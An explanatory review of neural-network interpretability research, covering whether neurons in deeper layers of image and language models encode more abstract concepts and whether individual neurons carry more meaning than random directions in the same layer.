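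The list can also change how abstract a neuron appears. Raters described one conv4 neuron as responding to horizontal lines, while the method labelled it "crosswalk". A neuron whose concept is missing from Broden may get no label. Later methods, including the one in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), let researchers use other lists, but that paper acknowledges that some neurons have functions too complicated to describe in simple terms, or functions that differ between weak and strong activations.

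Bau and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. But depth alone was not enough to produce them. The longer study examined the last convolutional layer of 12 networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. Almost all had AlexNet's architecture or a close relative, yet they had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its inputs contained no colour. These results agree with Yang and colleagues' theory, in which the effect of depth depends on the training target. All these counts concern Claims A and B. For Claim C, the group ran a separate experiment in which they rotated a layer's axes.

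### Neurons that respond to a subject in any form

The best evidence that single neurons can encode abstract features comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to match each image with its caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models.

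One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and images of the written word "spider". By comparison, a face neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text. Another CLIP neuron responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". This is abstraction in the sense of invariance, and it goes well beyond tolerance for changes in pose or lighting, because a photograph of a spider and the printed word share almost no visual detail. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Ghiasi and colleagues that found CLIP features for death and for music, which also responded to images that were not visually similar.

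Goh and colleagues looked beyond the top-activating images. For a neuron they associate with Donald Trump, they hand-labelled about 650 images covering the range of its activations. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. It also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The group therefore compares such neurons to topics, in which the person produces the strongest response and associated subjects produce weaker ones. In a random sample of 50 neurons from the layer, they judged 76% interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Another 18% responded to several different things, each of which made sense on its own, and the group could not explain the remaining 6%.

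These neurons are the exception even within CLIP. The models represent the vast majority of people they recognise with combinations of neurons, not with a separate neuron for each person. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but that the team looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none. So Claim B is true of some concepts in this layer and false of others. The same layer also contains neurons for surface features of text, such as the ending "-ing".

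The drawback of this invariance is that a neuron that responds equally to a thing and to its name can't be used to tell them apart. When the group wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

It is also unclear how much these neurons depend on depth. Feucht and Bau emphasise that CLIP must represent high-level meaning to match images with captions, though they still find it surprising that single neurons encode some of these features. Goh and colleagues likewise suggest that the abstract features follow naturally from aligning vision with text. Their survey of neuron types covers only the last convolutional layer, so it cannot show at what depth this invariance begins.

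### Texture and simple features in late layers

A neuron labelled "dog" might be responding to fur rather than to the shape of a dog. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually named the shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that evaluates small patches separately and adds up the results, ignoring how the patches are arranged. It still classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well, so high accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that a network's late layers represent whole objects.

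Later work suggests that the preference for texture comes mainly from the training data rather than the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves made a network favour shape by training it on images with altered textures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) got a similar shift by cropping the training images less aggressively and adding simple distortions such as blur and noise.

The longer Network Dissection study retrained the object version of AlexNet to classify scenes. Of the 256 neurons in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. Of those that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and only 13 to a similar type of object. One neuron went from white dogs to waterfalls, which look somewhat alike but are otherwise unrelated.

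In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues measured abstraction in a third sense, the amount of computation a feature needs. They studied the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They rewrote the layer's activation vectors as combinations of 10,000 directions, about five times as many as it has neurons, and treated these directions, rather than single neurons, as the features.

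To measure a feature's complexity, they fitted a linear probe at each of the network's n layers to predict the feature's final value. Let I₁ be the information that the probe extracts from the first layer, meaning how much better it predicts the value than a guess made without any activations, and so on up to Iₙ. The complexity is

K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

Suppose a network has three layers. A colour feature with information values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a K of 0.1, and a whisker feature with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 has a K of 0.7. A feature is therefore complex if a linear probe can read it only near the end of the network. The measure assumes that every layer makes the feature as easy to read linearly as that layer can. If a layer holds an intermediate result that only later layers convert into a linearly readable form, K overestimates the feature's complexity.

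The simplest features included sky, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people had medium complexity, and ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. This order only partly matches how people would rank the features by abstractness. For example, curves needed more computation than features related to people, although people wouldn't call a curve more abstract than a person.

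All of these features come from the same late layer, so that layer contains both simple and complex features. The group compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After the third block, the running sum of the ResNet's block outputs already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. Later blocks passed this information on with little change and gradually built up the complex features.

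The complex features also mattered less to the network's decisions. The final class scores are weighted sums of the features, so the group could calculate each feature's average contribution to a score. At the end of training, simple features contributed most. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour features that are easy to compute. Complex features also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and the time it took to become readable.

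However, importance may also cause simplicity. After the first of 90 passes through the training data, important features were not especially simple. Over the rest of training, the average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of the most important 1% fell, and probes could read these important features in earlier and earlier layers. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features after each pass, so the same important features may have moved to earlier layers, or simpler features may have taken their place. In either case, the features that matter most to a decision don't need the network's full depth.

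### Are deeper neurons easier to interpret?

Abstract neurons could well be harder to interpret, and at least one automatic measure of interpretability can give them low scores because they are abstract. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) calculate a neuron's "clarity" by passing its top-activating images through a model such as CLIP and averaging the similarity between each pair. The score correlated strongly with human judgements, but they point out that it is low when a concept is so abstract that its images seem unrelated at first glance. A drop in clarity from one layer to the next could therefore mean that the later neurons are more confusing or that they are more abstract.

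In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate a neuron. For each of 767 neurons in nine networks, participants saw nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. With natural photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time in every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on newer and larger networks than on GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier.

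The group then calculated the rank correlation between each layer's average score and its position in the network. The correlation is 1 if every layer is easier to interpret than the one before and −1 if every layer is harder.

| Network | Correlation between depth and ease of interpretation |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | 0.64 |
| CLIP ResNet | 0.39 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 |
| ViT | 0.26 |
| DenseNet | 0.17 |
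| ResNet | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.09 |
| WideResNet | −0.16 |

Only the two CLIP correlations are statistically significant. (ViT stands for vision transformer, a transformer that takes patches of an image as its tokens.) In the other seven networks, depth was a poor predictor of how easy a neuron was to interpret. Networks with the same architectures as the CLIP models but trained only on ImageNet had much weaker correlations, 0.26 and 0.16. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones. But the CLIP models trained on 400 million images instead of about one million and also learned from captions instead of category labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of captions.

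The study also left out the first convolutional layers, because researchers can inspect those filters directly, so the correlations do not cover the textbook edge detectors. The task does not measure abstraction either, since a neuron that responds to red could get a perfect score. The 80% applies only to the images with the most extreme activations. When the new images came from around the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks tested, so participants understood a neuron's ordinary behaviour much less well than its strongest responses.

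In May 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported a flaw in the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's activation range. These images contain almost no information about the neuron's concept, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, apparently by using the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers. Relative to these baselines, the ViT was easier to interpret than ResNet-50, which reverses the original order. If the baseline also varies between layers, it could distort the correlations with depth, but Colin and colleagues did not test this.

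Their own study used two tasks without answer options. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions highlighted, and then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two of the models had learned from category labels, and the other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for general use: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone.

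The larger label-trained model was easier to interpret than any of the four foundation models, which were similar in size. It scored 86 on the clicking task, where chance is 50, while CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80 and the other two about 71. Participants' descriptions of its features also agreed more with one another and matched the images better. How well a model classified or segmented images did not predict its interpretability scores. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to these scores. They were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking task.

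Colin and colleagues examined only the final representation of each model, so their results don't show whether deeper layers are easier to interpret, but they give some indication of how ease of interpretation relates to abstraction. Features confined to a small region of the image were easier to interpret in both tasks, which puts concepts with no definite location, such as a mood or a type of event, at a disadvantage. But models that grouped things into broad categories much as people do, for example by placing a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, also tended to be easier to interpret. Both patterns are correlations across only six models.

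## What language models show layer by layer

A language model's training target, usually the next token, is the same kind of thing as its input, whereas an image classifier is trained to output labels. If training makes the later layers' representations more like the target, abstraction could rise through the earlier layers and then fall in the later ones. Most studies find that the last layer is not the best for tasks that depend on meaning, but they disagree about which layer is.

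### Syntax before semantics

The early evidence came from BERT, a 2018 model from Google that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by guessing hidden words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) kept the weights of a 24-layer version fixed and trained probes on it for eight labelling tasks. These included part of speech, one of the simplest (whether "run" is a noun or a verb), and coreference, one of the hardest (whether "him" and "the hurt man" refer to the same person). Each probe received only the activation vectors for the words it was labelling, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to be in those vectors already.

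The group located each task in two ways. First, they trained a series of probes, starting with one on only the word vectors that enter the model and adding one layer each time. They recorded how much each added layer raised the score, then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these gains. If layer 2 adds 6 points, layer 8 adds 2 and the others add nothing, the task's average layer is (2 × 6 + 8 × 2) / 8 = 3.5. Second, they trained one probe on all the layers at once, let it learn a weight for each, and averaged the layer numbers using those weights.

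Both methods put parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. A 12-layer BERT showed the same general order.

The stages overlap a great deal, though. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was generally spread across the whole network. Individual sentences could also break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying "toronto" as the thing being smoked, a semantic role.

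It is also debatable whether this order reflects increasing abstraction. The label "noun" applies to thousands of unrelated words, so it is already very abstract in the sense of invariance. The amount of context needed to assign a label clearly grows from the first task to the last. Tenney and colleagues add that a probe can show that information is present but not how the model uses it.

Their probes sometimes got worse when the last one or two layers were added. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) ran similar tests on Dutch text and found that performance generally stopped improving before the last layer.

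### From repeated words to topics

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined single MLP neurons in a 16-layer model that predicts the next token. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a recurring topic).

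The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", a pattern that combines a topic with particular words. One in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, whatever the wording.

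Only one student judged each neuron, and the line between shallow and semantic is a matter of opinion. A second test did not rely on human judgment. For each of 1,600 neurons, the group deleted the last token from the 50 top-activating inputs and measured how much the activation changed. The activation changed less in the upper layers, so neurons there depend less on the last token.

Geva and colleagues also examined how the neurons affect the output. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The group compared this vector with the model's output weights for every token in the vocabulary to find the token that the neuron promotes most. They then checked whether that token came next in the input that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004%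 for a random guess.

The layers with the most semantic neurons are also the ones where neurons start to promote particular words. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 inputs that activated it most, such as text ending in "in large". A neuron can therefore respond to something fairly abstract and still promote a specific word. However, single neurons rarely determined the prediction. In at least 68% of cases, the token that a feed-forward layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

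### A peak in the middle

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses a geometric measure called intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where a layer's activation vectors lie. A wire bent into a spiral takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to identify any point on it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

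The estimate comes from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly along a line, reaching twice as many neighbours means going twice as far. On a sheet, it means going about 1.41 times as far, because area grows with the square of the distance. In d dimensions the factor is about 2^(1/d), so a factor of 1.07 suggests roughly ten dimensions. The group applied an estimator based on this idea to the vectors for 10,000 random 20-word passages.

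In tests of six language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, intrinsic dimension tended to peak in the middle layers. Probes for semantic properties did best around that peak, while probes for surface properties got worse with depth.

The group then used each layer to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They had about 20 hours of brain scans from each of three people, and electrode recordings from nine others who heard a 30-minute podcast. In the language models, the layer that predicted brain activity best was 40% to 70% of the way through the network. It was usually the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension or the one next to it. But next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Across all layers of the language models and three speech models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity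 was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrode recordings.

In one 6.9-billion-parameter model, the peak appeared only during training and settled at layer 13, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it. But a high intrinsic dimension doesn't by itself make a representation abstract. Cheng and colleagues built random features with an even higher intrinsic dimension, but they predicted the brain scans poorly, with a correlation of about 0.04 compared with over 0.1 for the models' best layers. Intrinsic dimension counts coordinates without showing what they stand for. The case for abstraction in the middle layers therefore rests mainly on the semantic probes, with the brain data as indirect support.

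In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how useful each layer's vectors were on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They also report a mid-network valley in prompt entropy in models that predict the next token. Prompt entropy measures how spread out the token vectors within one text are, while intrinsic dimension compares vectors from different texts. A valley in prompt entropy can therefore coincide with a peak in intrinsic dimension, because the tokens of one text can become more alike while the differences between texts become richer.

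A comparison with image models suggests that the training target explains why language models' performance peaks at intermediate layers. In four vision transformers, accuracy on ImageNet rose through to the final layers. These models were trained to predict labels, reconstruct hidden patches or match altered versions of an image. A fifth model, AIM, was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers.

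### Why the last layers turn back to words

A next-token model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final activation vector by that token's output weights. The last layers therefore have to arrange their vectors by which word comes next, and this can conflict with arranging them by meaning. "My pet is a" and "Mi mascota es un" mean the same thing, so a layer that represents meaning should place them close together. Predicting the next token favors separating them in the final layer, because one may continue with "dog" and the other with "perro". The opposite can happen with "She sat down at the" and "The results appear in the", which should be far apart in a layer that represents meaning but may end up close together in the final layer if both continue with "table".

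Late neurons fit this explanation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of a medium-sized GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the output vectors of MLP neurons with the output weights of every token. They found prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a related set of tokens and leave most others unchanged, and suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a related set. One prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

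Prediction neurons became more and more common from about halfway through the network, with a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was much the same in all five copies and in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research.

Suppression neurons were more active when the next token actually belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and correct an overconfident prediction. One neuron in the model's last layer had almost no effect on the ranking of tokens but made its predictions less confident. Such neurons are hard to place on a scale from concrete to abstract because their main role is to adjust the output.

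Language models also have many word-specific neurons near the input. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. They looked in the first half of the network for token detectors, which are neurons that activate almost every time a few particular tokens appear and almost never otherwise. The largest model had 5,351 of them, most of which each responded to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

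More than 80% of these detectors pushed the residual stream away from the tokens that activated them. A detector for "weather" lowered the score of "weather" and raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it. The model therefore starts removing information about the current word in its early layers, while preparing to predict the next one. This is consistent with the middle layers being less tied to individual words than the first and last layers.

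Voita and colleagues also found that many neurons in the first half of the layers never activated on their test data, while the second half did not have many such neurons. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were inactive. They propose that early layers have enough neurons to reserve one for each common word or phrase, but that later layers have far too few to do the same for every fine-grained meaning. If so, later layers could be more abstract as a whole (Claim A) while their individual neurons are less likely to each represent a single concept (Claim B).

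### Disputes about the peak

Studies from 2026 support the idea that the last layer is rarely the best, but not that the best layer is always in the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on a multilingual collection of tasks. In all of them, intermediate layers did better than the final one. A good fixed choice was the input to the feed-forward part of a layer about 60% of the way through the network.

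*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found instead that scores on classification, retrieval and similarity tasks rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually one of the last few, but not consistently the last. Information about individual words was hardest to recover in the middle layers, but semantic scores did not rise there. This is a problem for the simple account of a peak, because a layer can become less tied to words without getting better at representing meaning.

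Which layer works best also depends on how researchers turn a text into one vector. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models on 13 datasets. When they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, the best layer was in the early part of the network in 61.1% of runs. When they used the vector of a special summary token instead, the best layer was in the late part in 66.8% of runs.

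A likely reason is that averaging preserves information about which words a text contains, which is often enough to classify it. A review containing "awful" and "boring" is probably negative, and a probe can learn that from an early layer. High scores on such tasks therefore don't require an abstract representation, which also weakens Skean and colleagues' comparisons of how useful different layers are.

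In the main comparison, which covered models that read text in both directions, the best layer beat the last by only three percentage points on average. Batra and colleagues tested only four small transformers that predict the next token, and only on multiple-choice questions, where the best layers were spread fairly evenly over the network. Their results are therefore weak evidence about large language models, but they do show that which layer counts as "the most abstract" can depend on the task.

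### Comparing trained and random networks

A trend across layers may not come from learning. Even in a transformer with random weights, attention mixes in information from other positions at every layer, so later vectors depend on more of the text. Text itself is also structured, since most words are rare and many occur in particular contexts. Researchers therefore need to check whether a trend also occurs in an untrained network before attributing it to training.

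Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like Colin and colleagues, they used directions from sparse autoencoders as features. They trained a new autoencoder for each layer they examined in each version of the model.

Three versions had random weights. One was the model before training. In another, the group replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. The third was the same, except that it kept the trained token vectors at the input and output. A fourth version, used as a control, had the trained weights, but each occurrence of a token entered the model as fresh random noise, so "dog" had a different vector every time it appeared.

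The group used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to score 100 random features from each autoencoder. The model read texts that strongly activate a feature and wrote a description of the feature. It then saw texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

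| Version of the model | Interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises with depth |
| Random weights (three versions) | Often similar to the trained model | Mostly lower, with no similar rise |
| Trained weights, noise as input | Near chance | High in every layer |

The scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped. The gap was larger in the smallest models. The autoencoders also reconstructed activation vectors from the trained and random versions with broadly similar accuracy. So a researcher could find thousands of features with good descriptions in an untrained network.

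The features themselves were different. In the untrained model, one feature in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant sports shoes or simulators for practising tasks. In a version with random weights, a feature in layer 28 responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Features like these are easy to describe or predict because they depend on a single token, and a random network can pass a token's identity from layer to layer without learning anything.

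Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. For each feature, they took the texts that activate it most and calculated what share of the total activation fell on each distinct token. If these shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature with all its activation on "dog" has an entropy of 0, because its only share is 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. A feature with half its activation on "dog", a quarter on "perro", and an eighth each on "puppy" and "barking" has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

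Average entropy rose from layer to layer only in the trained models. In the random versions, features with high entropy, which respond to many different tokens, tended to have low interpretability scores, meaning that their descriptions usually failed. The trained model had some features with both high entropy and a high score. These are the best candidates for learned abstractions, because a description can capture what their many different tokens have in common.

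This is better evidence for Claim A than a rising interpretability score would be, because it includes a comparison that shows the architecture and the text aren't the whole explanation. Geva and colleagues collected annotations only for a trained model, so their results can't rule out that explanation. The problem also extends beyond sparse autoencoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well small sets of MLP neurons could classify texts. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 82.7% with the trained neurons and 79.8% with those of a randomly initialised model.

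Token entropy is only a proxy for abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Noise can raise it, which is why the control version had high entropy in every layer. Spelling variants can raise it too. A detector that responds equally to six forms of "school" has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, which is more than the 1.75 bits of the dog feature that works across two languages. Conversely, a feature that was active only on the full stop after a sarcastic sentence would have an entropy of 0, even though it represents something quite abstract.

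The measure also covers only the tokens that activate a feature, not the ones it promotes. A late feature that raises the scores of tokens for years could activate on "in", "since", "until" and "circa", which would give it a high entropy even though it affects only a narrow set of words. Entropy can therefore keep rising towards the end of a network even as the last layers return to representing specific words.

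## Are single neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Claim C is that single neurons are more meaningful than random directions in the same layer, where a random direction is a random weighted combination of the layer's neurons. If random directions were just as meaningful, a "dog neuron" would be only one of many directions that represent dogs. The first direct test, in 2013, found no difference. Later tests found a difference that was large in a late layer of an image network but small in the residual streams of language models.

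### The 2013 comparison

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activate a neuron with the images that most activate a random direction. As before, φ(x) stands for the activation vector of image x, and e_i for the direction with all its weight on neuron i. For a neuron, they searched a set of images that the network had not seen in training for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

which means the image with the highest reading on that neuron. They looked at several images at or near this maximum. For the comparison, they replaced e_i with a direction v whose weights they drew at random:

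x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩

They ran the test on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet. Then they described what the images in each row had in common. The digits that most activated one MNIST neuron shared a straight diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet rows also seemed meaningful for both neurons and random directions.

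Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions were as meaningful as single neurons. This is often paraphrased as a finding about random groups of neurons, but a random direction gives every neuron in the layer its own weight, and about half of the weights are negative. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so in a layer of 256 neurons a typical weight is about 1/16, and no single neuron dominates the weighted sum.

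Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If neurons were special carriers of meaning, the images that most activate a neuron would have more in common than those that most activate a random direction.
2. In fact, both sets of images have about equally much in common.
3. So neurons are not special, and the meaning is in the layer's activity as a whole.

Szegedy and colleagues saw a parallel in word vectors, lists of numbers that some language programs use to represent words. Directions among these vectors capture relations and analogies, but individual coordinates probably mean nothing.

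The premise that the digits in a neuron's row have as much in common as those in a random direction's row rests on the researchers' own impression. They gave no score, did not count how many neurons and directions passed or failed, and did not ask people to judge the rows without knowing which came from neurons. They also used flexible descriptions. They called one neuron sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. Including an "or" makes it easier to fit a description to ten digits.

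The other premise is that a more meaningful direction would have more similar images at the top of its list. But the top of the list shows only a tiny part of what a neuron does, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis does not explain the network's behaviour on other inputs. A neuron could be much more selective than a random direction even if its top images look no more alike.

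### Why almost any direction can look meaningful

A layer with two neurons is enough to show this. Suppose it represents photos of dogs, cars and cats, and we measure activations relative to a reference level, so they can be negative. The last column gives the reading along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), calculated as 0.6 times neuron 1's activation plus 0.8 times neuron 2's.

| Class average | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along v |
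|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cars | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cats | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.98 |

Suppose each class has 1,000 photos, and the readings within each class have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest dog reading will then be about 0.76, while the ten highest car readings will all be around 0.9 or more. The top ten images for v will therefore all be cars, and anyone who inspects them will conclude v is a car direction.

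Most directions give a list like v's, because some class always has the highest average reading and fills the top of the list. On graph paper, cars come first for every direction between 45 and about 158 degrees, cats from there to about 292 degrees, and dogs for the rest. Only directions close to one of these three boundaries give a mixed list.

The top images for neuron 2 are also all cars, but neuron 2 is a much better car detector than v. The average car scores 1.0 higher than the average dog on neuron 2, but only 0.2 higher along v. The direction v mainly separates cats from cars and dogs, which isn't visible in the top ten images.

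Real layers have many more neurons and classes, but as long as a layer groups similar images together, most directions will have some group at their far end. Random directions can also look meaningful in language models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators found patterns in BERT about as often for random directions as for the model's own coordinates. The 2013 result is therefore weak evidence against Claim C, because its method would probably have made random directions look meaningful whether or not neurons are special.

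### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used a score instead. They took conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, and applied a random rotation Q to the activations of its 256 neurons. If f(x) is the original activation vector, Qf(x) is a new list of 256 numbers, each measuring the activation along a random direction. These directions are at right angles to one another, like the original axes.

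A rotation loses no information. It preserves all distances between activation vectors, and the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, recovers the original vector exactly. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so a network that undoes the rotation before the next layer gives the same answers as the original. Any difference in how meaningful the 256 numbers are must therefore come from the choice of axes.

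The group then counted how many different concepts had a detector, using the same measure of overlap with labelled images as in their layer-by-layer comparison. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. If most directions were meaningful, the rotation should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many. The group also tried partial rotations, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation got closer to the full one. Bau and colleagues concluded that meaningful directions are unusual and that the network had learned to line them up with its neurons.

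The score is stricter than the 2013 test about what counts as meaningful, which is probably why it picked up a difference that the test missed. To count as a detector, a rotated direction has to outline one labelled concept across the whole dataset. Such a direction blends 256 neurons and tends to mark patches of many different things, even though its top few images may well look alike.

The experiment covers only one layer of one network, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of neurons grows or shrinks with depth. The concept list is as limited as before, so some rotated directions may have a consistent meaning that the method misses. The method also considers only a direction's highest values. That makes sense for neurons after ReLU, which have no negative values, but rotated directions have both positive and negative values, and the method ignores whatever the negative ones represent.

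The advantage may also depend on the training method. When Bau and colleagues retrained the same design with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, the number of concepts with detectors fell significantly, even though accuracy was no worse (50.5%, compared with about 50.0% for the ordinary version). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training, with much the same effect as their random rotation.

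Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared neurons across networks without using concept lists. They reasoned that if a layer's axes were arbitrary, two separately trained networks might learn the same arrangement of images, but their axes would line up only by chance. Rotating one network's axes should then not change how well their neurons match. They measured the match by pairing the two networks' neurons to maximize the average correlation between partners, splitting neurons between several partners where the networks differed in size.

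Neurons matched best in their original axes in every comparison between image networks with different random starting weights, architectures or training sets. The match got steadily worse as the axes were rotated further. This held in both early and late convolutional layers, so Claim C does not seem to be specific to a network's later, more abstract layers. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, a random rotation of the filters visibly removes nearly all trace of the edge detectors.

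This test shows that the same neurons recur across networks. Neurons could recur without corresponding to anything people have a word for, so the test does not answer the slightly different question that Bau and colleagues asked. Khosla and Williams remark that most hidden neurons do not seem to have a clear meaning, which is one reason they wanted a measure that needs no labels.

### Why a network might favour its neurons

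The usual explanation is that the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture treats differently from all others. This is mainly because most networks apply nonlinear functions to each neuron separately.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with weighted sums of 2 and −2. ReLU turns (2, −2) into (2, 0). If ReLU instead acted along axes rotated by 45 degrees, so that one axis pointed in the direction of (2, −2), the vector would be (2.83, 0) in the new axes. ReLU would leave it unchanged, and rotating back would give (2, −2) again. Because ReLU's effect depends on the axes it acts along, a network that relies on it to delete some things and keep others has to arrange its weighted sums to fit the neurons' axes.

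Without the nonlinear function, the axes would be interchangeable. If a layer's output is rotated, the next layer's weights can include the reverse rotation, and the network computes the same thing. Khosla and Williams note that researchers have used this argument to justify ignoring the axes, but that the argument leaves out nonlinear functions like ReLU.

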